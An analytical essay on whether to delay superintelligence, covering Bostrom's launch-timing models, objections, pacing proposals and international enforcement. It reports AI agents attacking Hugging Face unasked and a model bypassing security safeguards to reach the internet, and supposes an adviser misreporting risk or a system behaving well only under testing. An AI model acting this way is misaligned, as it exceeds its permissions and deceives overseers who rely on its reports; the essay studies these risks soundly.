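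Dai acknowledges that the proposal is dangerous if the AI isn't aligned, because better strategy would help it to take over. Another commenter objects that plenty of people already realise that building superintelligence now is unwise, but they lack the power to coordinate the world. Good advice would help more if rival governments could all check that it was impartial. Strategic skill can't fully replace moral judgement, because a strategist still needs to know what to aim for. But avoiding extinction and keeping options open are useful on most moral views, so people could make good use of strategic advice before settling their values.

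### Using limited advisers while people think

In MacAskill's own plan for the long reflection, AIs would do moral philosophy, supply arguments and perhaps create new experiences that people could learn from, while people judged what is right. People might then gradually hand decisions over to AIs, possibly over a very long time. This plan keeps some of the benefits of building AI early, and if a weaker system gave bad advice, it would be easier to replace than a superintelligence.

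It would still be hard for people to remain the judges. Dai describes philosophical debate as a tree in which every argument has replies and every reply has replies of its own. If each has just three, there are about 59,000 arguments at the tenth level and 3.5 billion at the twentieth. No one could read all the arguments an AI could write, so people would have to let it choose which branches to show them. Dai expects many to be tempted to let it tell them the conclusion too, especially if new technologies raise urgent questions faster than people can think about them. A pause on those technologies would make this middle course much safer by giving people time to check which branches the AI had left out.

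He also points out that AIs may give different answers to different people. If every faction consults an adviser that shares its outlook, thousands of years of assisted reflection could make each one better at defending what it already believed. The factions could share advisers, but they would first have to agree on which ones.

### Needing good judgement to get better judgement

The difficulty of choosing an adviser is circular, and it is worth stating exactly:

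1. People want a moral adviser because their own judgement isn't reliable enough for some questions.
2. To choose an adviser that will improve their judgement, they have to tell better moral judgement from worse.
3. They have to do this with the judgement they already have, which is the one they wanted to improve.

People who are poor at moral reasoning won't necessarily choose bad moral advisers. A weak chess player can still identify a grandmaster by looking at who wins, but moral advisers have no equally obvious record of success or failure.

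Gradual improvement might solve this problem. People could judge early thermometers partly by whether they agreed with the sense of touch. They later came to trust thermometers over touch because different thermometers agreed with one another and gave steady readings for freezing and boiling water. Ethics also has a few fixed points that nearly everyone accepts, such as that pointless suffering is bad, but they help little with questions about population size or digital minds.

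Suppose people are wrong about 20 moral questions out of 100. They would recognise 15 of these mistakes if an adviser explained them well, but no explanation would ever convince them about the other five. Each generation of people and advisers corrects half of the recognisable mistakes, makes one new mistake and chooses the next generation of advisers. (The numbers are invented.) The result depends on which kind of mistake the new ones are:

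| Generation | Total mistakes if later generations can recognise the new ones | Total mistakes if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 15.0 |

In the middle column, gradual improvement removes most of the mistakes but never the original five. In the right-hand column, things improve for three generations and then get worse. The people involved wouldn't notice, because by their own standards they would be getting steadily closer to the truth.

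So gradual improvement avoids this circularity only for mistakes that somebody involved can recognise. Forethought's interviewer Fin Moorhouse doubts that having AIs grade their successors would work well enough. Rejecting every moral conclusion that seems weird is also dangerous, because people may then select for advisers that never tell them about their worst mistakes, and could lock in something mediocre.

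People who reflect without AI face the same circularity, since they use their judgement to choose the teachers, books and institutions meant to improve it. The circularity therefore doesn't show that reflection has to come before superintelligence. But unless people keep the power to replace their advisers, they can't count on being able to use a correction that arrives in the tenth generation. To make such corrections more likely, they could keep some of the earlier advisers running and leave some communities out of the process. If these outsiders objected to a later conclusion, they might just be behind, but their objection would give people a reason to reconsider it.

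## Do the benefits and risks justify a delay?

Most people who favour delaying superintelligence do so because it might kill everyone, though another possible reason is to settle moral questions first. If researchers can make superintelligence safer over time, waiting could save billions of lives. But during a delay, people would keep dying of diseases that a superintelligence might cure, and other technologies could cause a catastrophe.

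### Two arguments from 2003

In his 2003 paper on AI ethics, Bostrom favoured developing superintelligence quickly, but with great care, because he thought that somebody would probably build it eventually, so humanity would have to take the risk at some point. Once built, it could protect people from other dangers, such as weapons made with advanced nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). If nanotechnology came first, people would face both dangers rather than just the one from superintelligence.

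Suppose nanotechnology has a 10% chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence has a 20% chance. Humanity's chance of survival is then 80% if superintelligence comes first and 72% (0.9 × 0.8) if it comes second. This comparison assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If researchers could use the extra years to reduce its risk to below about 11%, waiting would be better.

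In *Astronomical Waste*, another paper from 2003, Bostrom estimated how many people could live if humanity settled other galaxies. Each century of delay loses a huge number of possible lives, but only a tiny fraction of the total, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the resources stay usable for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years wastes 1% of them. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of about 10 million years. The two papers are consistent, since both favour whatever minimises the total risk. The first adds an empirical guess that moving faster would minimise it.

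### The case for a ban

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, guess the opposite. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers don't choose a modern AI system's goals, because they train the system instead of writing its goals into it. They think a superintelligence trained this way would probably end up with goals that keeping people alive wouldn't help it achieve. It would be able to take the resources people need to live, and nobody would get a second attempt at building it safely. They regard extinction as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's.

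They want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure behind it and on research into better algorithms. Their treaty would have no end date, but they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps once genetically engineered geniuses can help.

Near-certainty is hard to get from an argument with several steps. If each of the three steps above were 90% likely given the earlier ones, the chance of extinction would be 73%. That would still be horrifying, and most people would want a ban even if the chance were much lower.

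### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds superintelligence, though more slowly. About 170,000 people die every day. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal heart condition, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. His paper takes a person-affecting view, so its analysis doesn't count the interests of future generations.

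The simplest version of his argument compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today can expect about 40 more years. If a superintelligence cured ageing, people might keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, roughly 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years (1/0.0007). If the chance that the launch kills everyone is *x*, launching raises life expectancy when

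(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%. More generally, let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly chance of dying before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of life before and after. Launching is then better if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Limit if life is as good as now | If twice as good | If ten times as good |
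|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Bostrom still uses similar numbers. In November, IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reported that he expects advanced AI could eventually raise average life expectancy to 1,200–1,400 years, an estimate it described as theoretical. Replying to a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which he also posted on the forum LessWrong, he said he had picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate that life expectancy can go up even if the risk is high.

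The 97% limit also depends on two assumptions that commenters questioned. One is that everyone gets the treatment. If only 1% of people got it, average life expectancy would rise to just under 54 years, and the limit would fall to 25%. The other is that nothing worse than death can happen. If a failed launch meant 1,400 years of misery, as bad as the good outcome is good, the limit would be just under 49%.

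### A rule for when to launch

People can also launch later, when it is safer. Let *p* be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone. Suppose people die of other causes at a rate *m* per year, and safety research shrinks *p* at a rate *k* per year. To keep the rule simple, suppose life after a successful launch is so long that people care only about reaching it.

Waiting slightly longer has a cost and a benefit:

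- Some people die before the launch. This costs them the long life only if the launch would have succeeded, so the cost is *m* × (1 − *p*) per year.
- The launch becomes less likely to fail. The benefit is *k* × *p* per year.

It is worth waiting while *kp* is greater than *m*(1 − *p*). Rearranging this, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

*p* = *m* / (*m* + *k*).

With 40 years of life expectancy, *m* is 1/40, or 0.025. If the risk starts at 50% and *k* is 0.1, waiting a year lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points and costs the average person about 1.25 points of their chance of a long life. So they should wait, and keep waiting until the risk reaches 20%:

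| Rate of safety progress (*k*) | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait from a starting risk of 50% | Average person's chance of a long life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 71% (already below this) | None | 50% |
| 0.1 | 20% | About 9 years | 64% |
| 0.7 | 3.4% | About 4 years | 88% |

In the first row, people accept a 50% risk of extinction because safety improves too slowly to be worth waiting for.

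Bostrom's own formula for the best waiting time, in Appendix A of his paper, is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p*₀ is the starting risk and *r* is the same as *k*. This means launching when the risk reaches (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). The only difference from the simple rule is the −*m*₁, which appears because Bostrom also counts the years that people live before the launch. When risk falls by 10%, 50% or 1% a year, his formula gives waits of 9.4 years, 3.9 years and none, so the simple rule is a good approximation.

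Even in this model, a life expectancy of a billion years would not favour launching immediately, though a commenter objected that it would have done so in nearly every case. As life expectancy grows without limit, *m*₁ goes to zero and the best wait falls only from 9.4 years to 9.1. A smaller benefit makes much more difference. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the best wait would be about 20 years.

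Here are some of Bostrom's results for other starting risks:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Never |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

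The last column is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's view of the risk. Even there, in the model, a permanent ban is best only if safety improves little or not at all. With safety progress of 1% a year, the best delay is a few decades. So someone who accepts Bostrom's framework and Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism should want a long pause, whose length depends mostly on *k*.

The rule assumes that everyone has the same chance of dying, that people know *p* and *k*, and that *k* stays constant. It also gives no weight to anyone born later. But a later generation that ran the same calculation would get the same threshold, so the rule doesn't delay the launch forever.

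### Impatience, caution and the worst off

Bostrom also runs his models with a discount rate of 3% a year, which makes the later centuries of a long life count for almost nothing. Discounting reduces the value of 1,400 years of life from 35 times that of 40 years to about 1.8 times. The highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never falls from 97% to about 44%.

Discounting therefore favours waiting, but other adjustments pull the other way. With a starting risk of 50%, the best waits are:

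| Assumptions, each added to those above it | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | None | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| People are averse to risk | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

Few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and the last row takes this into account. Even so, people in this row would launch while the chance of killing everyone is still 48% with slow progress, or 21% with faster progress. In the slow-progress column, the wait ranges from zero to 29 years, so modest changes in what people value can matter as much as the facts about AI.

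The best launch date also differs from person to person. Suppose one person has 10 years to live and another has 60, and each one's chance of dying is constant. If the risk starts at 50% and *k* is 0.1, then under the simple rule, the best choice is to launch now for the first person and to wait between 12 and 13 years for the second. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor generally have less to lose and more to gain. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, as prioritarians think it should, the best date moves earlier.

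This depends on who counts as worst off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, about seventy years is a full life and further years add little. The young then have the stronger claim, since a failed launch could kill them before they reach seventy. Bostrom thinks people find this view attractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

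### Pausing at the last moment

So far *k* has been constant, but researchers may learn much faster once they have a finished system to study. Bostrom therefore separates the period before anyone can build the system from the period when somebody has it but delays deploying it widely. In his main scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months of the second period, 25% a year for the next year, 5–10% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year after that.

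Those first 16 months or so cut the risk nearly in half. In many of the scenarios it is best to launch at about that point, because further waiting adds little safety. Bostrom's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also finds that it is often better to build the system faster, so that the rapid safety gains start sooner. In one scenario where the system would normally take five years to build and the starting risk is 20%, the best launch date comes 3.7 years before the system would otherwise have been ready.

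The slogan depends on these rates of progress, which Bostrom invented. If the finished system teaches researchers less than he hopes, rushing towards it only brings the danger sooner. The launches aren't very safe either. In his first scenario, if the risk is 50% when the system is ready, the recommended pause lasts 16 months, and the launch that follows still has a 26% chance of killing everyone.

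He also adds safety tests. A system with a 30% risk, for example, fails them 30% of the time. People then launch sooner if the tests go well and later if they don't. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. But the model assumes that dangerous systems fail more often. A superintelligence that behaved well only while people were testing it would pass, and people would launch it sooner as a result.

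### The people who don't exist yet

The fiercest objections to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are to its leaving out future generations. In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, calls this person-affecting view "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for public decisions, and asks what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. Suppose people in 1800 had had a machine with a 10% chance of ending ageing and a 90% chance of killing everyone. By this reasoning they should have switched it on, and most likely nobody alive today would have been born.

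Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it could be one part of a better view, or one group in a moral parliament. He wants to know what each part implies. He also thinks it describes how governments act less badly than a view on which all possible future people count equally. Governments spend much more on people alive today than on preventing climate change, and they leave later generations with large debts.

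Habryka rightly answers that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction. Another commenter cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked "in the most straightforward and unqualified way" didn't find extinction uniquely bad. But such quick answers may be weak evidence of what people would think after considering everything extinction would prevent.

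Even a little concern for future people makes the best wait much longer. One commenter rebuilt the model and supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make the launch safer for later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. People alive today would still have a life expectancy of about 1,000 years, while the chance of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%.

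Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival can use the same rule with a different *m*. Binder's model from 2021, which Bostrom summarises, sets the one-off risk of superintelligence against the background risk that something else destroys humanity first. The deaths of individuals no longer count as a reason to hurry, so *m* becomes the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If we put this at 0.1% and again start from a 50% risk, the waits are much longer:

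| Rate of safety progress (*k*) | Wait if only existing people count | Wait if only humanity's survival counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | None | About 170 years |
| 0.1 | About 9 years | About 39 years |
| 0.7 | About 4 years | About 8 years |

If safety never improved, the second view would also favour launching now, provided that superintelligence would end the background risk and nothing else could, because humanity would otherwise be sure to die out eventually. This is Bostrom's nanotechnology argument again, and it fails if *k* is large enough compared with the background risk.

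In a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, AI makes people richer but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and society chooses how long to run it. The best stopping point depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value to people. Running the AI for a long time can be worthwhile if each doubling of wealth is equally good, but society should stop much sooner if people who are already rich gain little from more money. It should accept far more risk if the AI also lowers death rates, since longer life keeps its value better than money does.

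### Staking everyone on a gamble

A patient chooses their own surgery, and nobody else dies if it goes wrong. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks developers need informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, though not from everyone, since that would amount to a ban. He also expects most people to refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, complains that Bostrom's paper leaves out much of what people want, such as their children's happiness and the world's survival.

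Bostrom replies to Kulveit that a patient can make their own decision and still want someone to analyse the options. His models are meant to inform the choice, whoever makes it. He agrees that people have these other preferences, and points out that concern for children favours waiting while concern for elderly parents favours hurrying. But he leaves the wish for the world not to end to possible future work, so his analysis omits the preference that matters most here.

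Häggström doesn't accept that the paper is only an analysis. He says its caveats let Bostrom deny that he is recommending anything, while readers, including the heads of AI companies, come away with a case for moving fast. The complaint seems fair. Bostrom writes that the models don't support any particular policy on their own, but he also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that it is appropriate only if future people don't count.

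A majority vote wouldn't fully solve the problem of consent, because the minority would still have to take the risk. A delay also forces people who would rather hurry, such as those dying of cancer, to wait. Commenters disagreed about whether preventing a cure from arriving harms these patients or merely fails to help them. If a delay only fails to help them, it is much easier to justify than a launch that kills people who never agreed to it.

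Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk could also stand for the fraction of people who die at launch. Launching would then raise average life expectancy even if it were certain to kill 97% of people, as long as the other 3% lived for 1,400 years (0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years). Hardly anybody would call this acceptable. And anyone who cares about future people should think the original gamble, a 97% chance of killing everyone, is even worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild.

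Bostrom replied that the 97% was a claim only about what raises life expectancy, not about what is acceptable. He added that actively killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not, and that a world where some die and others live for centuries is very unequal. The distinction between killing and letting technology advance is the stronger of these two points, but it helps developers less than it may seem, because launching a system they think might kill everyone is hardly just letting technology advance.

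### How high is the risk?

Nobody can reliably measure *p*. Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano, who helped invent the debate method for supervising AI, both put it near 50%, but they aren't estimating quite the same thing. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. Christiano's 50%, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, is the chance of disaster if people press ahead as fast as they can. Christiano wants to pause work on better algorithms for the most advanced AI until security and alignment have caught up.

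These are two people's judgements, and others who have thought hard about the question give figures from around 1% to 99%. However, the simple rule shows how much safety progress it takes to justify some delay at any given risk. Waiting is worthwhile if *k* is greater than *m*(1 − *p*)/*p*. If only existing people count, this gives:

| Chance that a launch now kills everyone | Safety progress needed to justify waiting (*k*) |
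|---|---|
| 5% | 0.475 |
| 20% | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.025 |
| 90% | 0.003 |

Anyone who puts the risk at 50% should therefore favour some delay if safety research can reduce it by 2.5% a year. That seems a modest requirement, though alignment training often generalises poorly, and nobody knows how fast the risk would fall. Someone who puts the risk at 5% needs to be very optimistic about safety research to favour a delay, unless they also care about future generations. In that case, with a background risk of 0.1% a year, a *k* of 0.02 is enough to justify some delay.

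All of this assumes that the delay ends. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress relies on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause now would probably mean that nobody ever builds superintelligence. If the risk starts at 50% and *k* is 0.1, a nine-year wait raises the average person's chance of a long life from 50% to 64%, but that gain disappears if the pause has more than about a 21% chance of becoming permanent. If only humanity's survival counts, the 39-year wait is still worthwhile unless that chance exceeds about 47%. Whether a pause would become permanent, or backfire in some other way, depends on how governments carry it out.

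### What good advice would change

AI advisers could raise *k* by helping researchers find flaws in new systems, which is part of the reason Bostrom expects such rapid progress once a finished system exists. They could also lower *m* by helping to develop medicines, or lower the risk of extinction from other causes by helping governments avoid wars and counter new bioweapons.

Suppose again that the risk starts at 50%, with *m* at 0.025 and *k* at 0.1. Doubling *k* and halving *m* turn out to be equally good for the average person, but they have opposite effects on the wait:

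| | Best wait | Risk at launch | Average person's chance of a long life |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help from advisers | 9 years | 20% | 64% |
| Safety progress twice as fast | 7.5 years | 11% | 74% |
| Half as many deaths from other causes | 15 years | 11% | 74% |

Faster safety research can lengthen the wait. If *k*, the speed of that research, were only 0.01, people would launch immediately, but if advisers raised it to 0.1, waiting nine years would become worthwhile. Someone who opposes a delay because safety research is too slow should change their mind if AI starts to speed it up.

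Some of this help could come from systems well short of superintelligence. A commenter on Bostrom's paper argues that people can hope to become wiser and better coordinated without building superintelligence. Bostrom says better medicine would justify a longer delay. If researchers expected to cut the rate of ageing by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would lead to fewer deaths than waiting 10 years does now. But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence. He told commenters that longevity research has been slow so far and that AI might speed it up, which is another reason he would pause late.

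The decision to launch would also depend on an estimate of *p*, and people might well ask an AI adviser for it. If the true risk is 50% and the adviser says it has fallen to 20%, people who follow the rule with *k* at 0.1 will launch nine years too early. An adviser whose goals favored a launch would only have to misreport that one number, and people couldn't check it against the outcome until after the launch.

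## Could a delay be made to work, and who would decide?

Calculations about the best launch date assume that somebody can stop AI development and restart it at will. Nobody can do that today. The delays that people are proposing differ mainly in what they would forbid:

| Form of delay | What it restricts | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Training more capable systems and, in strict versions, making the chips and doing research on algorithms | Never, or once the world meets a demanding condition |
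| Pause | Much the same, perhaps with exceptions for safety research | After a set time, or once developers pass some test |
| Pacing | The speed of progress, for example how soon a company may use a new model to build the next | It doesn't, because the rules apply to each new generation |
| Hold before deployment | The release of a finished model | When its safeguards are ready, often within weeks |

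Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. A hold before deployment may not slow that growth, because a company can withhold a finished model from customers and still use it to build the next one. If the model doubles the speed of research, capability researchers can do six months' worth of work during a three-month hold.

### From a ban to a speed limit

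The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and keep control.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), Carlsmith argued that people should at least "build the brakes", so that they can slow down if the evidence calls for it. He thinks that if the world could start and stop a delay rationally, it should probably delay for at least a few years. But he objects to demanding formal proof or near-total consensus before development continues, because wars and pandemics remain a danger in the meantime. Whether this objection applies to the Statement depends on how broad its "broad" consensus has to be.

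The companies' position changed quickly over the following months. In June, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wanted mandatory testing for risks such as bioweapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In July, he and 1,170 other employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. They didn't ask anyone to use these tools yet, which probably made it easier for people who disagree about timing to sign.

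By September Amodei wanted an actual slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do. He feared that in 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. His plan has three steps:

- Leading companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the access of an employee.
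- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states, especially China.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, adds Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to the supporters and names Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia as a dissenter.

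On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for American law. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, meaning those with the most capable models. In Parekh's summary:

- **Risk assessment:** companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing:** the government or licensed third parties test models, and can block training as well as release.
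- **Embedded evaluators:** outsiders work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do.
- **A speed limit:** a company has to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Pacing:** above certain capability thresholds, no company can train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. But a regulator who blocks a company's training until its safety improves has paused that company, and if no company could meet the standard, all of them would have to pause. So his remaining disagreement with people who want a conditional pause is largely about whether developers should stop until somebody shows that it is safe to continue, as those people propose, or continue until a test shows that they should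 stop, as he prefers.

### What companies have slowed so far

Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company wants the time to protect the models from theft and improve their alignment. Anthropic has also held back new frontier models from general release until it gets better at detecting misuse, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model to make later ones more capable. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

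OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). But not every developer is slowing down. The day before Anthropic announced its own delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that nobody will be able to stop AI after six more generations of models. Voluntary waits of 14 days would then add up to 84 days. Amodei also proposes a legally required initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Over six generations, that comes to about 12 to 18 months. In September he wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it for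 alignment. By his own standard, the voluntary wait is much too short, and the proposed legal one may be just about long enough. In practice, the legal wait would gain less time, because researchers would keep working with older models while they waited.

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added that these limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve (Landymore 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He would be right if OpenAI decided when to raise them. But the proposal also requires developers to show they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold, which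 could be a real limit if an independent body judged the evidence.

### What governments have said

On 29 September, six AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House is considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

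Congress may go further. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, has called AI regulation a top priority for the party's new majority. States have led so far, and some in Washington want a federal law that overrides state laws. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, although he is otherwise critical of Anthropic.

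China's government criticised the September essay, which had also called on Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". But President Xi Jinping has called for a global framework for governing AI, and the head of China's Ministry of State Security wants a system for managing AI's security risks. The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is far less than an agreement to slow down, but it would help the two governments learn of an accident early.

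### If a rival keeps going

The most common objection to delay is that a less careful rival will carry on. A company that slows down alone won't fall behind until it has used up its lead, but Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. They are also rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, and his legal waits could add up to more than that. America would then lose its lead unless the export controls widened it or China slowed down too.

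Carlsmith thinks the incentives between countries may be better than people assume. In his example, if your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% risk of extinction. If your rival does, the risk is 60%, and if both go slowly, it is 10%. To compare the choices, we also have to put a value on the futures in which people survive. Suppose a government gives a future led by its own country 100 points, one led by its rival 50, a shared one 75 and extinction 0. If both countries rush, each is equally likely to win. The government's expected scores are then:

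| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Government holds back** | 67.5 | 20 |
| **Government rushes** | 50 | 35 |

The government should rush if its rival rushes and hold back if its rival holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, in which the government would do better by rushing whatever its rival did. With these scores, the government should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 46% chance that its rival will too. Inspections could make a deal possible just by raising that chance.

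But suppose the government thinks a future led by its rival would be worth 0 points and a shared one 50. Holding back together then scores 45, while rushing alone still scores 50, so the government would rush whatever its rival does. Political leaders who treat a rival's victory as no better than extinction therefore make an agreement much harder. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins." A government that doesn't believe in the extinction risk would also rush, and Carlsmith accepts that some governments may not believe in it.

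The export controls in Amodei's plan could give the United States enough of a lead to slow down safely, but they also give Beijing a reason to see the slowdown as a way of keeping China behind. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei also wants Washington to stop chip smuggling and China's remote access to data centres abroad. If China were asked to slow down too, it would presumably want something in return.

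### Watching chips and watching people

Chips are fairly easy to monitor. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and large data centres use a lot of power, so they are hard to hide. Inspectors could check the data centres, and chips could be built to report their location. Algorithms are much harder to control because a small team can work on them anywhere, though the team needs some chips to test its ideas.

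This limits how long controls on chips can work by themselves. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. If the leading developers stop completely, a secret project with far fewer chips could catch up:

| Secret project's share of the leader's computing power | If the requirement halves every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
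|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1% | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |

Progress might slow during a pause, since fewer people would be working on it. But it might be faster than in these estimates, because AI now does some of the research. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably enforce a pause for at least a few years by controlling chips, but doubts this would work for decades.

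A longer ban would have to stop people from doing research. To be confident that nobody was secretly improving algorithms, governments would need a surveillance system that Carlsmith finds "extremely scary". Even then, a rival might cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a huge secret bioweapons programme for years. This objection is strong against the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want, which covers research on algorithms, but much weaker against Amodei's speed limit, which regulators could enforce by inspecting a handful of companies.

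Some researchers hope that countries will restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. This wouldn't need a treaty, and it would need less surveillance of ordinary people. But it would stop working once a country learned to defend its data centres, and attacking a data centre could start a war.

### Who would say "go"?

Within one country, a regulator could make this decision without building any AI, just as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without making them. A developer could submit its evidence of safety to the regulator and start training only once the regulator approved. Amodei suggests that Congress could let an existing federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted.

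Finding a referee between countries would be much harder. Suppose an American company wants to train its next model and an international agency has to check that this is safe. The agency may need to see the company's algorithms, and if some of its inspectors come from China, American officials will expect the algorithms to reach Beijing. Any secret project would then benefit from them too. Governments could avoid the problem by forbidding all further progress, but Carlsmith thinks countries are less likely to join an agreement that gives them no way to continue.

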